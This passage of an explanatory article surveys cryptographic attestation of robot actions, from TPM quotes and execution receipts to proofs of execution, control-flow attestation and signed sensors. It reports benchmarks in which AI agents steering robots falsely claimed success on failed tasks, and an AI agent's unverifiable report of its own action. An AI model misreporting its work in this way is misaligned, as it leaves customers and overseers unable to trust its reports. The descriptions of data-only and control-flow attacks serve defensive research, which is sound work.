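# Can a robot prove what it did? Cryptographic attestation of physical actions

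## What a robot's claim to have acted contains

Cryptographic attestation of physical actions is the attempt to give a distant party checkable evidence that a machine did something in the physical world. Computer security has good tools for checking remotely who sent a message and which program a computer is running, but they can check only indirectly whether a parcel arrived, a floor is clean or a drone stayed outside a fence. The prover, meaning the robot together with whoever controls it, claims that an action took place. The verifier checks the evidence from a distance and accepts or rejects the claim.

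People want such evidence so they can pay for robot work nobody watched and settle who was responsible for what a robot did. The robot's own report is a poor substitute, even when nobody is cheating. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents that controlled simulated robot arms in 30 manipulation tasks and decided for themselves when they had finished. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, declared the task complete in 82.1% of the episodes it had failed. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9% of its failed episodes.

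A small job illustrates what there is to prove. A customer who is somewhere else pays the owner of a mobile robot to have it pick up an empty bottle from the floor of a hall and put it in a bin. *RODEO* (Groshev and Castelló Ferrer, 2026) reports a similar laboratory trial, in which a trash-collecting robot earned tokens. Some minutes later, the customer receives a message that the job is done.

### The links of the claim

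That one word packs together at least seven statements. Each can be false while the other six hold.

| Link | How it alone can be false |
|---|---|
| This robot did the job | The owner's other robot, same model and same program, carried the bottle, and the owner filed the report under the wrong name |
| It was running this software | A modified copy, with the speed limit near people removed, happened to issue the same commands |
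| The software issued these commands | A person drove the robot by remote control and filled in the list of commands afterwards |
| Its motors moved | The arm's motor had failed, and the owner lifted the arm by hand |
| Its sensors read these values | A program swapped the camera frames for cleaner ones from an earlier run |
| The bottle ended up in the bin | It bounced off the rim and rolled behind the bin, out of the camera's view |
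| That counts as the task | The bottle had come out of the same bin a minute before |

These gaps occur in real systems. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) made a physical robot arm do one thing while its telemetry, the sensor readings and machine states that a robot reports, showed it doing another. The last gap in the table can occur without an attacker. In one of Bai and colleagues' real-robot trials, the agent's program placed three dominoes, never checked the spacing between them, and reported the job complete.

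The links are logically separate, but trouble in one part of a machine tends to spread to others. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, divides such a system into four layers: sensors and motors, operating software, decision-making, and cloud services. Its central observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. For example, a false signal fed to a laser scanner spoils obstacle detection, and the planner then steers by the bad map. A verifier who wants to know about the bottle therefore has to ask about each link and what feeds into it.

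### Hashes, signatures and remote attestation

The existing tools start at the top of the table, with the identity of the machine and its software.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build two files that share a hash. A verifier who holds the hash of the robot's control program can therefore recognise that program without keeping a copy.

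A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot make a new one. A valid signature on the message "bottle in bin" shows that something that held the robot's private key signed those words and that nobody has altered them since, but it doesn't show whether the bottle is in the bin.

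A signed message also stays valid after it is sent, so an owner could save Monday's message and send it again on Tuesday. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and accepts only an answer whose signature covers that number.

If the private key is stored on an ordinary computer, the owner could copy it. Trusted hardware is a chip, or part of a chip, that holds a private key and runs code that the device's owner is assumed to be unable to alter. One common form is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), often a separate security chip. Another is the trusted execution environment, an isolated area inside a main processor, such as Intel's SGX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

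Remote attestation puts these pieces together. It is a signed report, made by protected hardware, of what software a device is running. With a TPM it goes roughly like this:

1. As the robot starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. Read-only code hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and so on up to the control program. These hashes are the measurements.
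2. The TPM folds each measurement into a register by the rule *new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)*, where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order of loading.
3. The verifier sends a nonce.
4. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using an attestation key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is a quote.
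5. The verifier checks that the manufacturer vouches for the key, that the nonce is the right one, and that the measurements match known good values.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gave such exchanges a common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as an informational document, not a standard. The attester is the device that produces the evidence. The verifier appraises that evidence using reference values (the known good measurements) and endorsements (statements, usually from the manufacturer, that vouch for the hardware). The relying party receives the verifier's result and acts on it. In the bottle example, the attester is the robot's on-board computer, the verifier might be a checking service, and the relying party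 is the customer deciding whether to pay. One party can be both verifier and relying party. "Attester" is a narrower term than "prover" because it excludes the owner.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a version of this exchange in which the signed data included both the nonce and a hash of an AI agent's recorded outcome, tying that outcome to the quote. The checking program accepted a quote from an unmodified system. It flagged a mismatch when Sokolov changed the measurement that stood for the AI model, flagged a replayed quote as stale, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine quote. Sokolov used a software emulation of the TPM, so the trial demonstrates the protocol but gives no evidence about the strength of any real chip.

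Attestation has three limits even when the chip is sound. First, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's trusted hardware, states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Second, when the developer keeps a program secret, Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a verifier who cannot inspect it learns only that something with a given hash is running, and must take the developer's word for what it does. Third, a nonce shows that the signing happened after the verifier asked, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the signed values may be much older, so a robot can put a new signature on yesterday's picture of a bin.

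### An attested machine and a performed action

Even if the customer knows that this robot runs this program, the bottle may still be on the floor. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, an Internet-Draft of April 2026, is devoted to this gap. Morrow and Sogomonian (2026) distinguish whether a system is trustworthy at a given moment from whether it performed a claimed action, and argue that standards cover the first in depth and the second hardly at all.

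In their industrial example, a control system passes attestation, which correctly verifies its identity and software, and then receives a command to change a configuration. The service that should pick up the change fails to restart, but the operator still gets a success message because the message only confirms that the command was sent.

The proposed remedy is an execution receipt. It contains an identifier for the particular request, the context (who asked, with what inputs), the claimed outcome, a reference to the signer's attested identity, a signature over all of this, and a time. Unlike an ordinary log of requests, it records the claimed outcome. For the bottle, a log might hold "customer asked for pickup at 14:00", while a receipt would add "robot reports bottle in bin, 14:06", signed by the machine that did the work. To check a receipt, the relying party verifies the signature, then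 the signer's attestation, then confirms that the request is the right one, and finally compares the claimed outcome with any outside evidence.

That final comparison is the difficult step, and the draft concedes that it may not always be possible. Without it, the customer has only a well-formed, attributable statement from the party that wants to be paid. Morrow and Sogomonian write that a receipt bound to the restart check "closes this gap" in the industrial case, but that is true only if the machine performs the check and reports it faithfully. *Outcome Binding for Authorized Actions and Independently Observed Effects* (Schrock, 2026), a draft from July, is more careful. It treats permission, the sending of a command and the observed effect as different facts, and a result signed by the executing party as still only a claim. Schrock writes that the scheme "proves signed claims and exact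 joins, not physical truth," even with further signed observations from other sources.

Both texts are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone may submit one, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The April draft never got past its first version and expired on 6 October 2026, apparently without a successor. Schrock's runs until 29 January 2027. The April draft is useful for its distinction but has no authority from the IETF.

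The proposal's first author, Morrow (2026), introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent in *EOV execution receipts as a VC issuance accountability layer*, a message to a mailing list on digital credentials. A list member, Joe Andrieu, asked the agent to unsubscribe, and it replied that it had. Andrieu wondered whether that was accurate, in a message preserved in a reply by Richter (2026). Morrow had helped write a proposal for verifying claimed actions, yet Andrieu could not verify its claim to have unsubscribed. The list's administrators could at least check the membership records, whereas the customer with the bottle has no such records.

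### Four kinds of record

The word "log" causes much confusion. Sergeev and Ikher (2026), in *The Witnessed Execution Protocol (WEXP)*, another individual draft submitted to the IETF, say that people frequently conflate logs, traces, approvals and attestations. For robots, it helps to distinguish four things.

A plain log is a file in which the robot's software records what happened, such as "14:06, bottle released over bin". Anyone who controls the disk can edit the file.

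A tamper-evident log makes later edits visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every hash after it. This works only if someone outside holds a recent hash or the owner can't reach the signing key. Otherwise the owner can rewrite the chain from the altered entry onward and leave no sign of the change. Chaining also doesn't correct or reveal an entry that was wrong when the software wrote it.

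An attested log comes with evidence of which program wrote it and on what hardware. Sokolov compares a software record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The comparison is a good one, but it makes the robot's log seem more trustworthy than it is, because a robot's operator could stage the scene its sensors record, which an airline does not normally do with a flight recorder.

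A log is true if its entries match what happened, and no property of the file can establish that. A pencilled notebook with no security may be true in every line. In the attack by Shen and colleagues, the malicious code altered the robot's messages before the communication system authenticated and encrypted them, so the messages arrived properly protected but false.

### Completeness and soundness

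Cryptographers describe how good a proof is with two numbers, and Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, in *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation*, carried the idea over to statements about physical objects in 2015, in work on proofs that use specially prepared objects. A proof is complete if a prover with a true claim can convince the verifier with high probability. It is sound if a verifier facing a false claim will notice with high probability. In symbols, for some small α and β:

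- completeness: Pr(accept | claim true, prover follows the rules) ≥ 1 − α
- soundness: Pr(accept | claim false) ≤ β, whatever the prover does

In mathematics, "whatever the prover does" means any feasible computation. For a physical claim, it also includes moving the furniture, warming a sensor or hiring a person. So a soundness figure for a robot means little without a list of which of these actions the proof assumes the prover won't take. Completeness also suffers, because sensors are noisy and an honest robot may fail the check in bad light.

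Neither property is useful alone, since a customer can get perfect completeness by paying for every "done" and perfect soundness by never paying. The rates published by Bai and colleagues imply that both agents they tested claimed success in almost every episode where they succeeded. A customer who believed these agents would therefore reject almost no honest work, but would pay for 82.1% of one agent's failures and 70.9% of the other's. Neither agent had a known motive to deceive. If somebody sent "done" every time, the customer would pay for every failure.

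The two properties also behave differently along a chain of links. If the customer requires separate evidence for each of the seven links and accepts only when all seven pass, the errors on true statements add up. When each check wrongly fails 1% of true statements, the customer may reject up to 7% of honest claims. A false claim contains at least one false link, and the prover has to get that link past its own check, so the chance of success is at most that of beating the weakest check. If a link has no check, a false statement about it always passes, and a prover who understands the system will cheat there. If the bottle is the unchecked link, a stronger signature on the software link does not protect the customer.

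### Who might falsify the evidence

How much a given proof is worth depends on whom it has to resist.

An outside attacker on the network between the robot and the customer is the easiest to defend against. Signatures reveal altered messages and nonces reveal replayed ones, as long as the keys stay secret.

Malicious software on the robot is harder to guard against because it can access the data before it is signed. In Shen and colleagues' scenario, it arrives inside a third-party software package and runs with ordinary user privileges. It steals no keys and leaves the official robot software untouched, so a verifier who measured only those files would find nothing wrong. Attestation can help, but only with the software it measures.

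The manufacturer installs the attestation key and vouches for it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises this process can forge evidence. Sokolov admits that hardware attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor without removing the need for it. The developer of the control program must also be trusted, and Imamura's design assumes a developer who supplies false reference values. A manufacturer would gain little by forging evidence about one bottle, but it could gain a great deal after an accident, when the records may show that its product was at fault.

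The AI system that steers a robot can also make false reports, and how often it does so varies widely with the test. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in most of its failures in Bai and colleagues' test, but in only 24% of its failed robot runs in *ICLWorld* (2026), where it gave up in the other 76%. *CodeActionBench* (2026) calls a success claim on a failed attempt an "overclaim", and its three agents overclaimed in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failures. Not all of these claims should be called lies. According to *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), an agent that reports success after no progress at all may have misjudged the scene or may be using the report as a default way to end the episode, and the test could not distinguish the two. The motive hardly matters to the customer, because the task is not done in either case. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies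 the problem beyond robots, in agents that misreport their own actions without any pressure to lie, and notes that Anthropic's system cards now score false completion claims.

The owner is the hardest case. The owner earns the fee, which gives them a motive, and they have two advantages that nobody else on the list has together.

Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and that in many cases the owner must not be able to extract its keys. Some widely used processors have failed to meet this requirement. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker with physical access to a machine with Intel's SGX or TDX, who reads the attestation key out of its memory and then forges reports at will. When researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack of this kind with a device on the memory bus, Intel replied in a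 security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that it still does not undertake to prevent such physical attacks. These are server processors, and a robot may carry a different chip with better physical protection. Nobody would go to such lengths over a single bottle, but a stolen key can sign any number of reports, so the effort should be weighed against the income from all the jobs the robot could falsely report.

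For data centres, Imamura sensibly advises against letting a party with a motive to cheat hold the hardware. A cloud customer can follow that advice by choosing another host. In the bottle job, the robot's owner has that motive, and the robot cannot work unless it is in the owner's possession, or at least in the hall.

The owner also controls the robot's surroundings. They can put a cardboard bin or a printed photograph in front of the camera, or drop the bottle in by hand while the robot makes the usual movements. After a successful run, they can take the bottle out and have the robot collect it again for a second fee. None of this requires opening a chip, and even a flawless chip would sign the resulting record.

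## Proving that the right program ran and issued the right commands

Remote attestation can show the customer which program is in the robot's memory, but not whether that program ran, which is what the customer is paying for. *APEX* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2020) points out that a device may never start the program it attests, or may start it and not finish. Malware may also change the code for the run and restore the original before the check. Ordinary attestation also doesn't tie a reported result to the program that supposedly produced it.

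Start-up measurements also miss the weights of a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements, if the weights load after the machine has booted. Feng and colleagues note that this is typically the case. The weights therefore need a separate check.

### How an unmodified program goes wrong

Even if the right program runs to the end, an attacker can make it do the wrong thing without changing its code. *OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes a robotic arm whose control program repeats a short loop. The program stores the latest command from a remote controller, reads a sensor that indicates whether the arm is ready, and then calls the function named in the command, using the parameters the command supplies. One of these functions moves the arm to a given position.

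The bug is in the code that reads the sensor. The program reserves 128 bytes for the reading but doesn't check how much data arrives, so a longer reading overwrites the neighbouring memory, which holds the command. An attacker who has tampered with the sensor can therefore change the command by sending an overlong reading.

If the attacker replaces both the function and its parameters, the arm performs whatever operation the attacker chooses. A subtler attack replaces only the parameters, so the arm performs the operation that the controller authorised but at a different position, where it may hit somebody. The program's hash is still correct, so attestation passes. The arm reports success, and Sun and colleagues warn that the controller may then order other arms to do follow-up work. The bottle robot could fail in the same way if an attacker changed "release at the bin" to "release one metre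 to the left".

Security researchers call this a data-only attack, because the program follows a legitimate path with bad data. A control-flow attack makes the program follow an illegitimate path. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that checks a variable and then calls one of two functions. When a function ends, the processor reads a return address from memory and continues from there. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the program finish one function and jump straight into the other, which no path through the program permits. In return-oriented programming, an attacker chains many such jumps and can often build arbitrary behaviour from the program's own instructions.

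### A proof of execution

A proof of execution is evidence that a given piece of code ran from start to end and produced a given output. APEX provides one for very small microcontrollers, single-chip computers that do jobs such as reading a sensor or switching a motor. These chips run at 1 to 16 MHz and can address about 64 kilobytes of memory. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues first presented the design as VAPE, in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019).

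An older design, SMART, attested the code and then jumped to its first instruction. That establishes that the code started, but a reset or an interruption a moment later could stop it without the verifier finding out. APEX runs the code first and attests it afterwards, and it adds a piece of hardware that monitors the processor in the meantime:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and four memory addresses. Two addresses mark the start and end of the region that holds the code, and two mark the region for its output. The verifier can send the code as well, or rely on a copy already on the device.
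2. Ordinary, untrusted software on the device writes the nonce and the addresses into a reserved area of memory and jumps to the first instruction of the code region.
3. At that instruction, the monitoring hardware sets a one-bit flag, called EXEC, to 1. No software on the device can write to this flag.
4. The hardware clears the flag to 0 if an interrupt or a reset occurs during the run, if the processor enters the region anywhere but at the first instruction, or if it leaves before the last. It also clears the flag if another component accesses memory directly during the run, if anything changes the code, the nonce or the addresses before attestation, or if anything except the code writes to the output region. Only a fresh start from the first instruction can set the flag again.
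5. An attestation routine in read-only memory computes a tag, *H = HMAC(KDF(K, nonce), code, output, settings)*. Here K is a secret key that the device shares with the verifier, KDF derives a one-time key from K and the nonce, and HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the key. The settings include the nonce, the four addresses and the flag.
6. The device returns the output and the tag. The verifier computes the same formula for the code it asked for, with the flag at 1, and accepts if the two tags match.

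Each rule in step 4 blocks a particular attack. If malware could change the code after the run, it could run its own program and then overwrite it with the expected one before attestation. If it could change the nonce, it could run the code on Monday, leave the flag at 1, and attach Tuesday's nonce to that run.

The tag isn't a digital signature, though people loosely call the result a signed output. HMAC uses the same key to make and check tags, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. That is fine for a customer who checks the robot's work personally, but it's a poor basis for a dispute, because the owner can claim that the customer made the tag. A device can avoid this problem by signing with a private key, which *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) includes as an option in its general description of proofs of execution.

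### The exact guarantee

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define security as a game. The attacker controls all the ordinary software on the device. The verifier asks for a run of code S at time t₁ and receives an answer at time t₂. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the answer even though

- S did not run on that device, complete and uninterrupted, between t₁ and t₂, or
- S did run in that interval, but the accepted output is not the output of that run.

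The scheme is secure if every attacker with feasible computing power has Pr(win) ≤ negl(l), where l is the nonce length in bits and negl is a function that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in l. This is a very strong soundness bound, but it applies only to the claim "this code ran here, just now, and produced this output".

The team checked the rules for the monitoring hardware by computer, which took about three minutes on a desktop. They then proved that anyone who could forge APEX's tag could also break VRASED, the underlying attestation scheme, whose security depends on HMAC.

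The proof holds only if the processor works as specified and the attacker cannot alter the read-only memory, induce hardware faults or obtain the key through physical access. Malware arriving over a network can do none of these, but the robot's owner, who has physical access to the chip, might manage one.

The guarantee also does not cover bugs in S. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues expect the verifier to find them by testing or formal analysis before sending the code. If S had been the robotic arm's faulty control loop, an overlong sensor reading could have changed the movement's parameters without clearing the flag, and the verifier would have received a valid proof of a harmful run.

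The verifier must also choose the boundaries of S carefully. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices*, which applies proofs of execution to neural networks on small devices, states that code processing a device's own sensor data should read the sensor hardware directly. If another program fetches the camera frame and passes it to S, the proof covers what S did with the frame but not where the frame came from.

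The researchers built a modified version of the MSP430, a common microcontroller, on a reprogrammable chip. Compared with the same processor with attestation alone, APEX needed 2% more registers and 12% more logic units, and it didn't slow the program down. Computing the tag took about 0.9 seconds at 8 MHz in the worst case, when code and output filled all 8 kilobytes of program memory. The public code includes three simulated attacks, which overwrite the program, its output or the reserved settings after the run. The hardware clears the flag in each case.

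### Runs that other tasks interrupt

The ban on interruptions is awkward for a robot, because a processor that has to correct a motor many times a second can't ignore everything else while one task finishes. Under APEX, any urgent interruption forces the task to start over. Resuming it instead would be unsafe, since malware could use the pause to change half-finished results in memory.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) addresses this conflict with PEARTS, a design that permits interruptions but protects the paused task from interference by other tasks, and even by a compromised operating system. The prototype runs on an ARM Cortex-M33, a commercial microcontroller, under an unmodified copy of FreeRTOS, a widely used real-time operating system. The paper describes the overhead as modest. For robots, compatibility with existing software may matter more than the exact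 overhead, because a manufacturer can hardly be expected to redesign a motor controller's schedule to accommodate a proof.

### Recording the path and the data

A proof of execution does not show which path the program took between its first and last instructions. Control-flow attestation adds a record of that path. The simplest version hashes the sequence of jumps into one short value, which the verifier compares with the values for legitimate runs. But every loop and branch multiplies the number of legitimate paths, so even a small program can have too many to list.

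OAT, a system by Sun and colleagues, avoids the list by combining a record with a hash. It stores one bit for each conditional branch, showing whether the program took it, and the destination of each jump that the program computes as it runs. Function returns are too frequent to store one by one, so OAT folds each return address into a running hash, *H = Hash(H ‖ return address)*.

The verifier then traces the run on a map of the program. At each fork, it follows the next item in the record, while keeping its own list of where each function should return. At the end, it compares its hash of the returns with the device's hash. A hijacked return address either produces the wrong hash or makes the record stop matching the map before then. Across five test programs, this method made the records 97% smaller than storing each return individually.

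Data-only attacks can leave the program's path intact, so detecting them requires another check. Each time the program legitimately writes a variable that matters to an operation, OAT stores a copy in ARM TrustZone, a protected part of many ARM processors. When the program next reads the variable, OAT compares its value with the copy. In the arm example, the spilled sensor data changes the command but not the protected copy, so OAT detects the change at the next read.

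Sun and colleagues call the combined property operation execution integrity. An operation has it if

- the program follows its map, with every function returning where it should, and
- for every critical variable, the value at each use equals the value that the last legitimate write left behind.

The compiler finds the variables that decide which branch the program takes, but a programmer has to mark others, such as the arm's command. The check also can't detect a value that was wrong from the start. If the robot's owner sends a different position through the normal command channel, the program stores it and reads it back correctly. To rule this out, a verifier has to compare the stored command with the one the customer gave.

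Sun and colleagues tested OAT on a HiKey development board with an ARM Cortex-A53 processor, which they acknowledge is rather powerful for the simple devices they had in mind. Their five programs controlled a syringe pump, a house alarm, a remotely steered device, a rover and a light. OAT lengthened the operations by 2.7% on average. The syringe pump's injection went from 10.19 to 10.38 seconds, and the rover had the largest increase, at 4.5%. The team also planted bugs like the one in the arm and used them to overwrite a function pointer, corrupt a critical variable and trigger an operation nobody had requested. The evidence revealed all three attacks. The researchers acknowledge that these tests are weak because they wrote both the bugs and the attacks.

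Dedicated hardware for this kind of recording would add a lot of logic and memory to the smallest chips. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues estimated that the least demanding such design they examined would roughly double the logic of an MSP430 and need 150 kilobytes of memory, on a chip that can address only 64. *Tiny-CFA* avoids this by building control-flow attestation on top of a proof of execution, so it needs only the hardware that supports that proof.

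A device can also withhold an incriminating record. The verifier will then distrust the device but won't know what went wrong. In TRACES, which Caulfield and colleagues built for the Cortex-M33, a supervisor in the protected part of the chip takes control when a timer expires, the program ends or the record fills its memory. It sends the report repeatedly and keeps the program paused until the verifier replies. This suits a device that performs one requested action at a time, but a drone could hardly pause its program in flight to wait for a reply. An owner can still block the report by disconnecting the radio, though the robot then stops working.

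### Whole missions and their timing

The systems described so far mostly check one requested operation. A delivery drone receives a destination and then makes its own decisions in flight, and an attack can come at any point. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore attests the entire mission, including its timing. A correct steering command can still crash a drone if it arrives late, and irregular delays can destabilise the control loop even when every deadline is met.

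The amount of data is the main obstacle. ArduCopter, a widely used drone autopilot, produced more than 3.1 million control-flow events per second during a test flight. When Wang and colleagues applied existing methods directly, the overhead reached 522%, enough to stop the drone from flying.

ARI divides the software into isolated compartments and records only some of them in detail. Inside a critical compartment, such as the one that keeps the drone level, it records the program's path through the code and the important variables. Elsewhere, it records only moves between compartments and their times. The isolation is essential because without it, an attacker could hijack unrecorded video software and use it to call the command that releases the parcel in mid-flight.

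ARI runs on both Cortex-A processors and the smaller Cortex-M ones. The team evaluated it on a drone, a rover, a syringe pump and an oxygen concentrator. With the drone's attitude controller in a critical compartment, the overhead was 10.7% and no real-time task missed its deadline. In three demonstrations, ARI detected attacks on timing, control and control flow. The team says ARI can record inconsistencies that make a sensor attack easier to suspect, but it can't confirm one.

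A mission report often arrives after the mission, too late to prevent an accident. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2026) splits the checking between the robot and a remote verifier. The robot checks short segments of the program's path while the program runs, and stores the results so that it doesn't have to check the same segment twice. The verifier does the fuller analysis, which takes account of how the program reached each segment. *ARTO* also tightens the protection of critical variables by checking that the program reads from a permitted memory address, as well as comparing values.

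Zhao and colleagues evaluated ARTO on autopilots for robotic vehicles, against control-flow and data-only attacks. They report that the overhead stayed within real-time limits and that operations finished faster than under earlier attestation and operation-integrity systems. A customer deciding whether to pay can wait for a verdict until the job is done, so the checks on the robot are mainly useful to people standing near it.

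### Checking the computation without seeing the data

All these designs depend on trusted hardware. Verifiable computation instead requires whoever performs a calculation to supply evidence that it was done correctly. A verifier can check that evidence without repeating the whole calculation. A zero-knowledge proof can also keep some of the inputs secret, so that the verifier learns only that the statement about them is true.

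Zero-knowledge proofs would be useful for robot logs, which may contain customers' addresses, camera images or a factory's layout. Suppose a drone's owner wants to show that it stayed outside a forbidden zone without disclosing its route. The drone's trusted chip signs the hash h of its position log at the end of the flight. The owner then proves the statement "I know a log L whose hash is h, and no position in L lies inside the zone". The verifier sees h, the boundary of the zone and the proof. The owner can't switch to a different log, because its hash would differ, and can't prove the statement if L contains a position inside the zone. But if the positioning receiver recorded false coordinates, the proof can be valid even if the drone entered the zone.

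*Hermes Seal* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to what self-driving vehicles report about their surroundings, so that other vehicles can check important results without seeing the manufacturer's model. The paper acknowledges that the scheme assumes honest inputs and doesn't enforce that the claimed model ran on real sensor data. It proposes a proof of execution from trusted hardware as future work. A proof of execution can tie the data to a particular device and program, and a zero-knowledge proof can then establish facts about the data without publishing it.

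Cryptographic proofs can take a lot of computing, which is a serious drawback for a controller that has to respond many times a second. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (Schlor and Allgöwer, 2026) presents a check that needs less computing, for a common arrangement in which a machine sends encrypted measurements to a cloud server and the server calculates the control signals. The encryption lets the server do arithmetic on numbers it can't read, but it doesn't stop the server from returning a wrong answer, whether to save money or to cause harm.

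One method checks whether a server ran the controller correctly by mixing test signals with the real measurement. The machine sends the server several copies of the true measurement and several artificial signals, all encrypted and in a secret random order. The server runs the controller on every signal. The machine accepts the result only if the outputs for the true copies agree with one another and the outputs for the artificial signals match the expected values.

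The machine uses sine waves to determine those values without running the controller. A stable linear controller turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, with a change in height and a shift in time that engineers can calculate in advance. The wave also keeps the controller's internal state changing. If the state stayed constant, a dishonest server could replay old answers.

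To change the control signal unnoticed, the server has to pick out all the true copies and none of the artificial signals. With r true copies and c artificial ones, a guess succeeds with probability

p = 1 / C(r + c, r),

where C(r + c, r) is the number of ways to choose r items out of r + c. With five of each, p is 1 in 252. If the machine changes the secret order so that the server has to guess correctly three times in all, the probability falls to p³, or about 1 in 16 million. The server could instead distort the controller's response only at certain frequencies, so the machine must also keep the frequencies of its test waves secret.

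This method is verifiable computation but not a zero-knowledge proof. It protects the machine from a dishonest server by keeping secrets at the machine's sensor and motor. It would not help the customer with the bottle, because the robot's owner controls the machine and could learn those secrets. For a customer who distrusts the owner, the cryptographic proofs are more promising, despite the computation they require. Schlor and Allgöwer cite work from 2023 and 2025 that applied SNARKs (short proofs that a computation was done correctly) to flight controllers.

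### An unplugged motor, an empty gripper and a blocked arm

Suppose the bottle robot is programmed to drive to the bottle, close the gripper, lift the arm, swing it over the bin and open the gripper, but somebody has unplugged the arm's motor. The processor still executes the same instructions and writes the same values to the motor's control pins. Nothing interrupts the code or alters its output, so the flag stays at 1. The robot therefore has a valid proof of execution, an intact control-flow record and perfect timing, even though the arm hasn't moved.

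A demonstration by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues has this weakness. Their fire sensor includes a function that sounds an alarm by writing "1" to the memory address connected to a buzzer, waiting two seconds and writing "0". They describe the result as sensors and actuators that "can not lie". A proof for this function establishes only the two writes and the wait. If the buzzer's wire were cut, the fire department would receive the same valid proof even though no alarm had sounded.

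The proof is also valid if the motor works and the arm makes every movement, but the fingers close a centimetre to the side of the bottle and the gripper comes up empty. The same is true if a chair blocks the arm halfway, because a program that sends its commands without checking the arm's position will still finish normally.

A better program would read a sensor in the joint and notice that the arm had stopped. It might try again, then give up and return an error. The proof would still be valid, but it would show that the run ended in an error, and the owner couldn't change that to a success without invalidating the proof. So a customer should insist on a program that measures the results of its own commands and includes the measurements in its output. An unplugged motor would show up in the same way, as long as the joint sensor still worked and gave accurate readings.

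In *TAT*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues apply this idea to attestation. They argue that control-flow and data-flow methods fail to capture a robot arm's motion, so they add measurements from its joints to check that the arm followed its intended path. On an open-source robot arm, their prototype detected various changes to the parameters that govern motion, and it added at most 0.14% to running time and 2.30% to memory use. With overhead this low, there is little reason to leave out the joint readings. However, they would not reveal the empty gripper, because an arm can follow the same path with or without a bottle.

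## Signing sensor readings at the source

A sensor in the arm's joint can reveal that a motor is unplugged only if its readings reach the customer unchanged. On an ordinary robot, several programs handle a reading before any of them signs it, and each could alter it. Signing the reading closer to the sensor means fewer programs can alter it first.

### Instruments on the other side's territory

The idea comes from nuclear arms control. One state can monitor another for underground weapons tests by placing seismometers on the other's territory. The host then physically controls an instrument that may incriminate it, much as a robot's owner controls the robot. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, built an unattended station for this purpose in the late 1970s, when negotiators were discussing further limits on underground tests.

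Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, described the solution that Sandia reached after nearly two decades of work. The monitoring state suspects that the host will forge, alter or resend data to hide a test, while the host worries that the monitor will fabricate evidence of a test that never took place. A single shared key wouldn't protect the host, because the monitor could use its copy to forge readings, as with APEX's tags. If the data were encrypted, the host couldn't see what the instrument was sending abroad.

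Simmons proposes chaining two or more authentication channels. Each party contributes one and needs to trust only that one. Everybody can read all the data at any time. A forgery goes undetected only if all the parties collude, and the parties can also prove to an outside arbiter that the data is authentic. In the bottle job, a rough equivalent would be a robot with two sealed signing chips, one from the owner and one from the customer. A reading would count only if both chips had signed it. The customer then couldn't invent a failed pickup, and the owner couldn't edit the record to turn a failure into a success.

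The scheme assumes that a suitable instrument already exists, so the only way to deceive is to manipulate its data. That assumption is easier to accept for a seismometer at the bottom of a borehole than for a camera on a robot, which the owner can reach at any time. Sandia continued to develop the approach. A later paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key authentication at all critical monitoring stations for treaties with many members. Hart and Rembold, in *Evaluation of the Geotech SMART24BH 20Vpp/5Vpp data acquisition system*, tested a borehole recorder while its cryptographic card was signing the data.

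### Trusted sensors for phones

Smartphones created a similar problem for ordinary businesses. A shop that rewards frequent visits with discounts has to trust the locations that customers' phones report, and customers have a reason to fake them. *Trusted sensors* (Saroiu and Wolman, 2014), a Microsoft patent filed in June 2010, proposes two ways to make such readings trustworthy.

The first design needs no new hardware beyond a TPM. A small, isolated system on the phone reads the sensor and the clock, and has the TPM sign both values together. The user's operating system runs in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), where it can't reach the sensor directly and can only pass on the signed reading. The design depends on the isolated system and the software that separates the two machines, so the phone has to check at start-up that it is loading the right versions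 of both.

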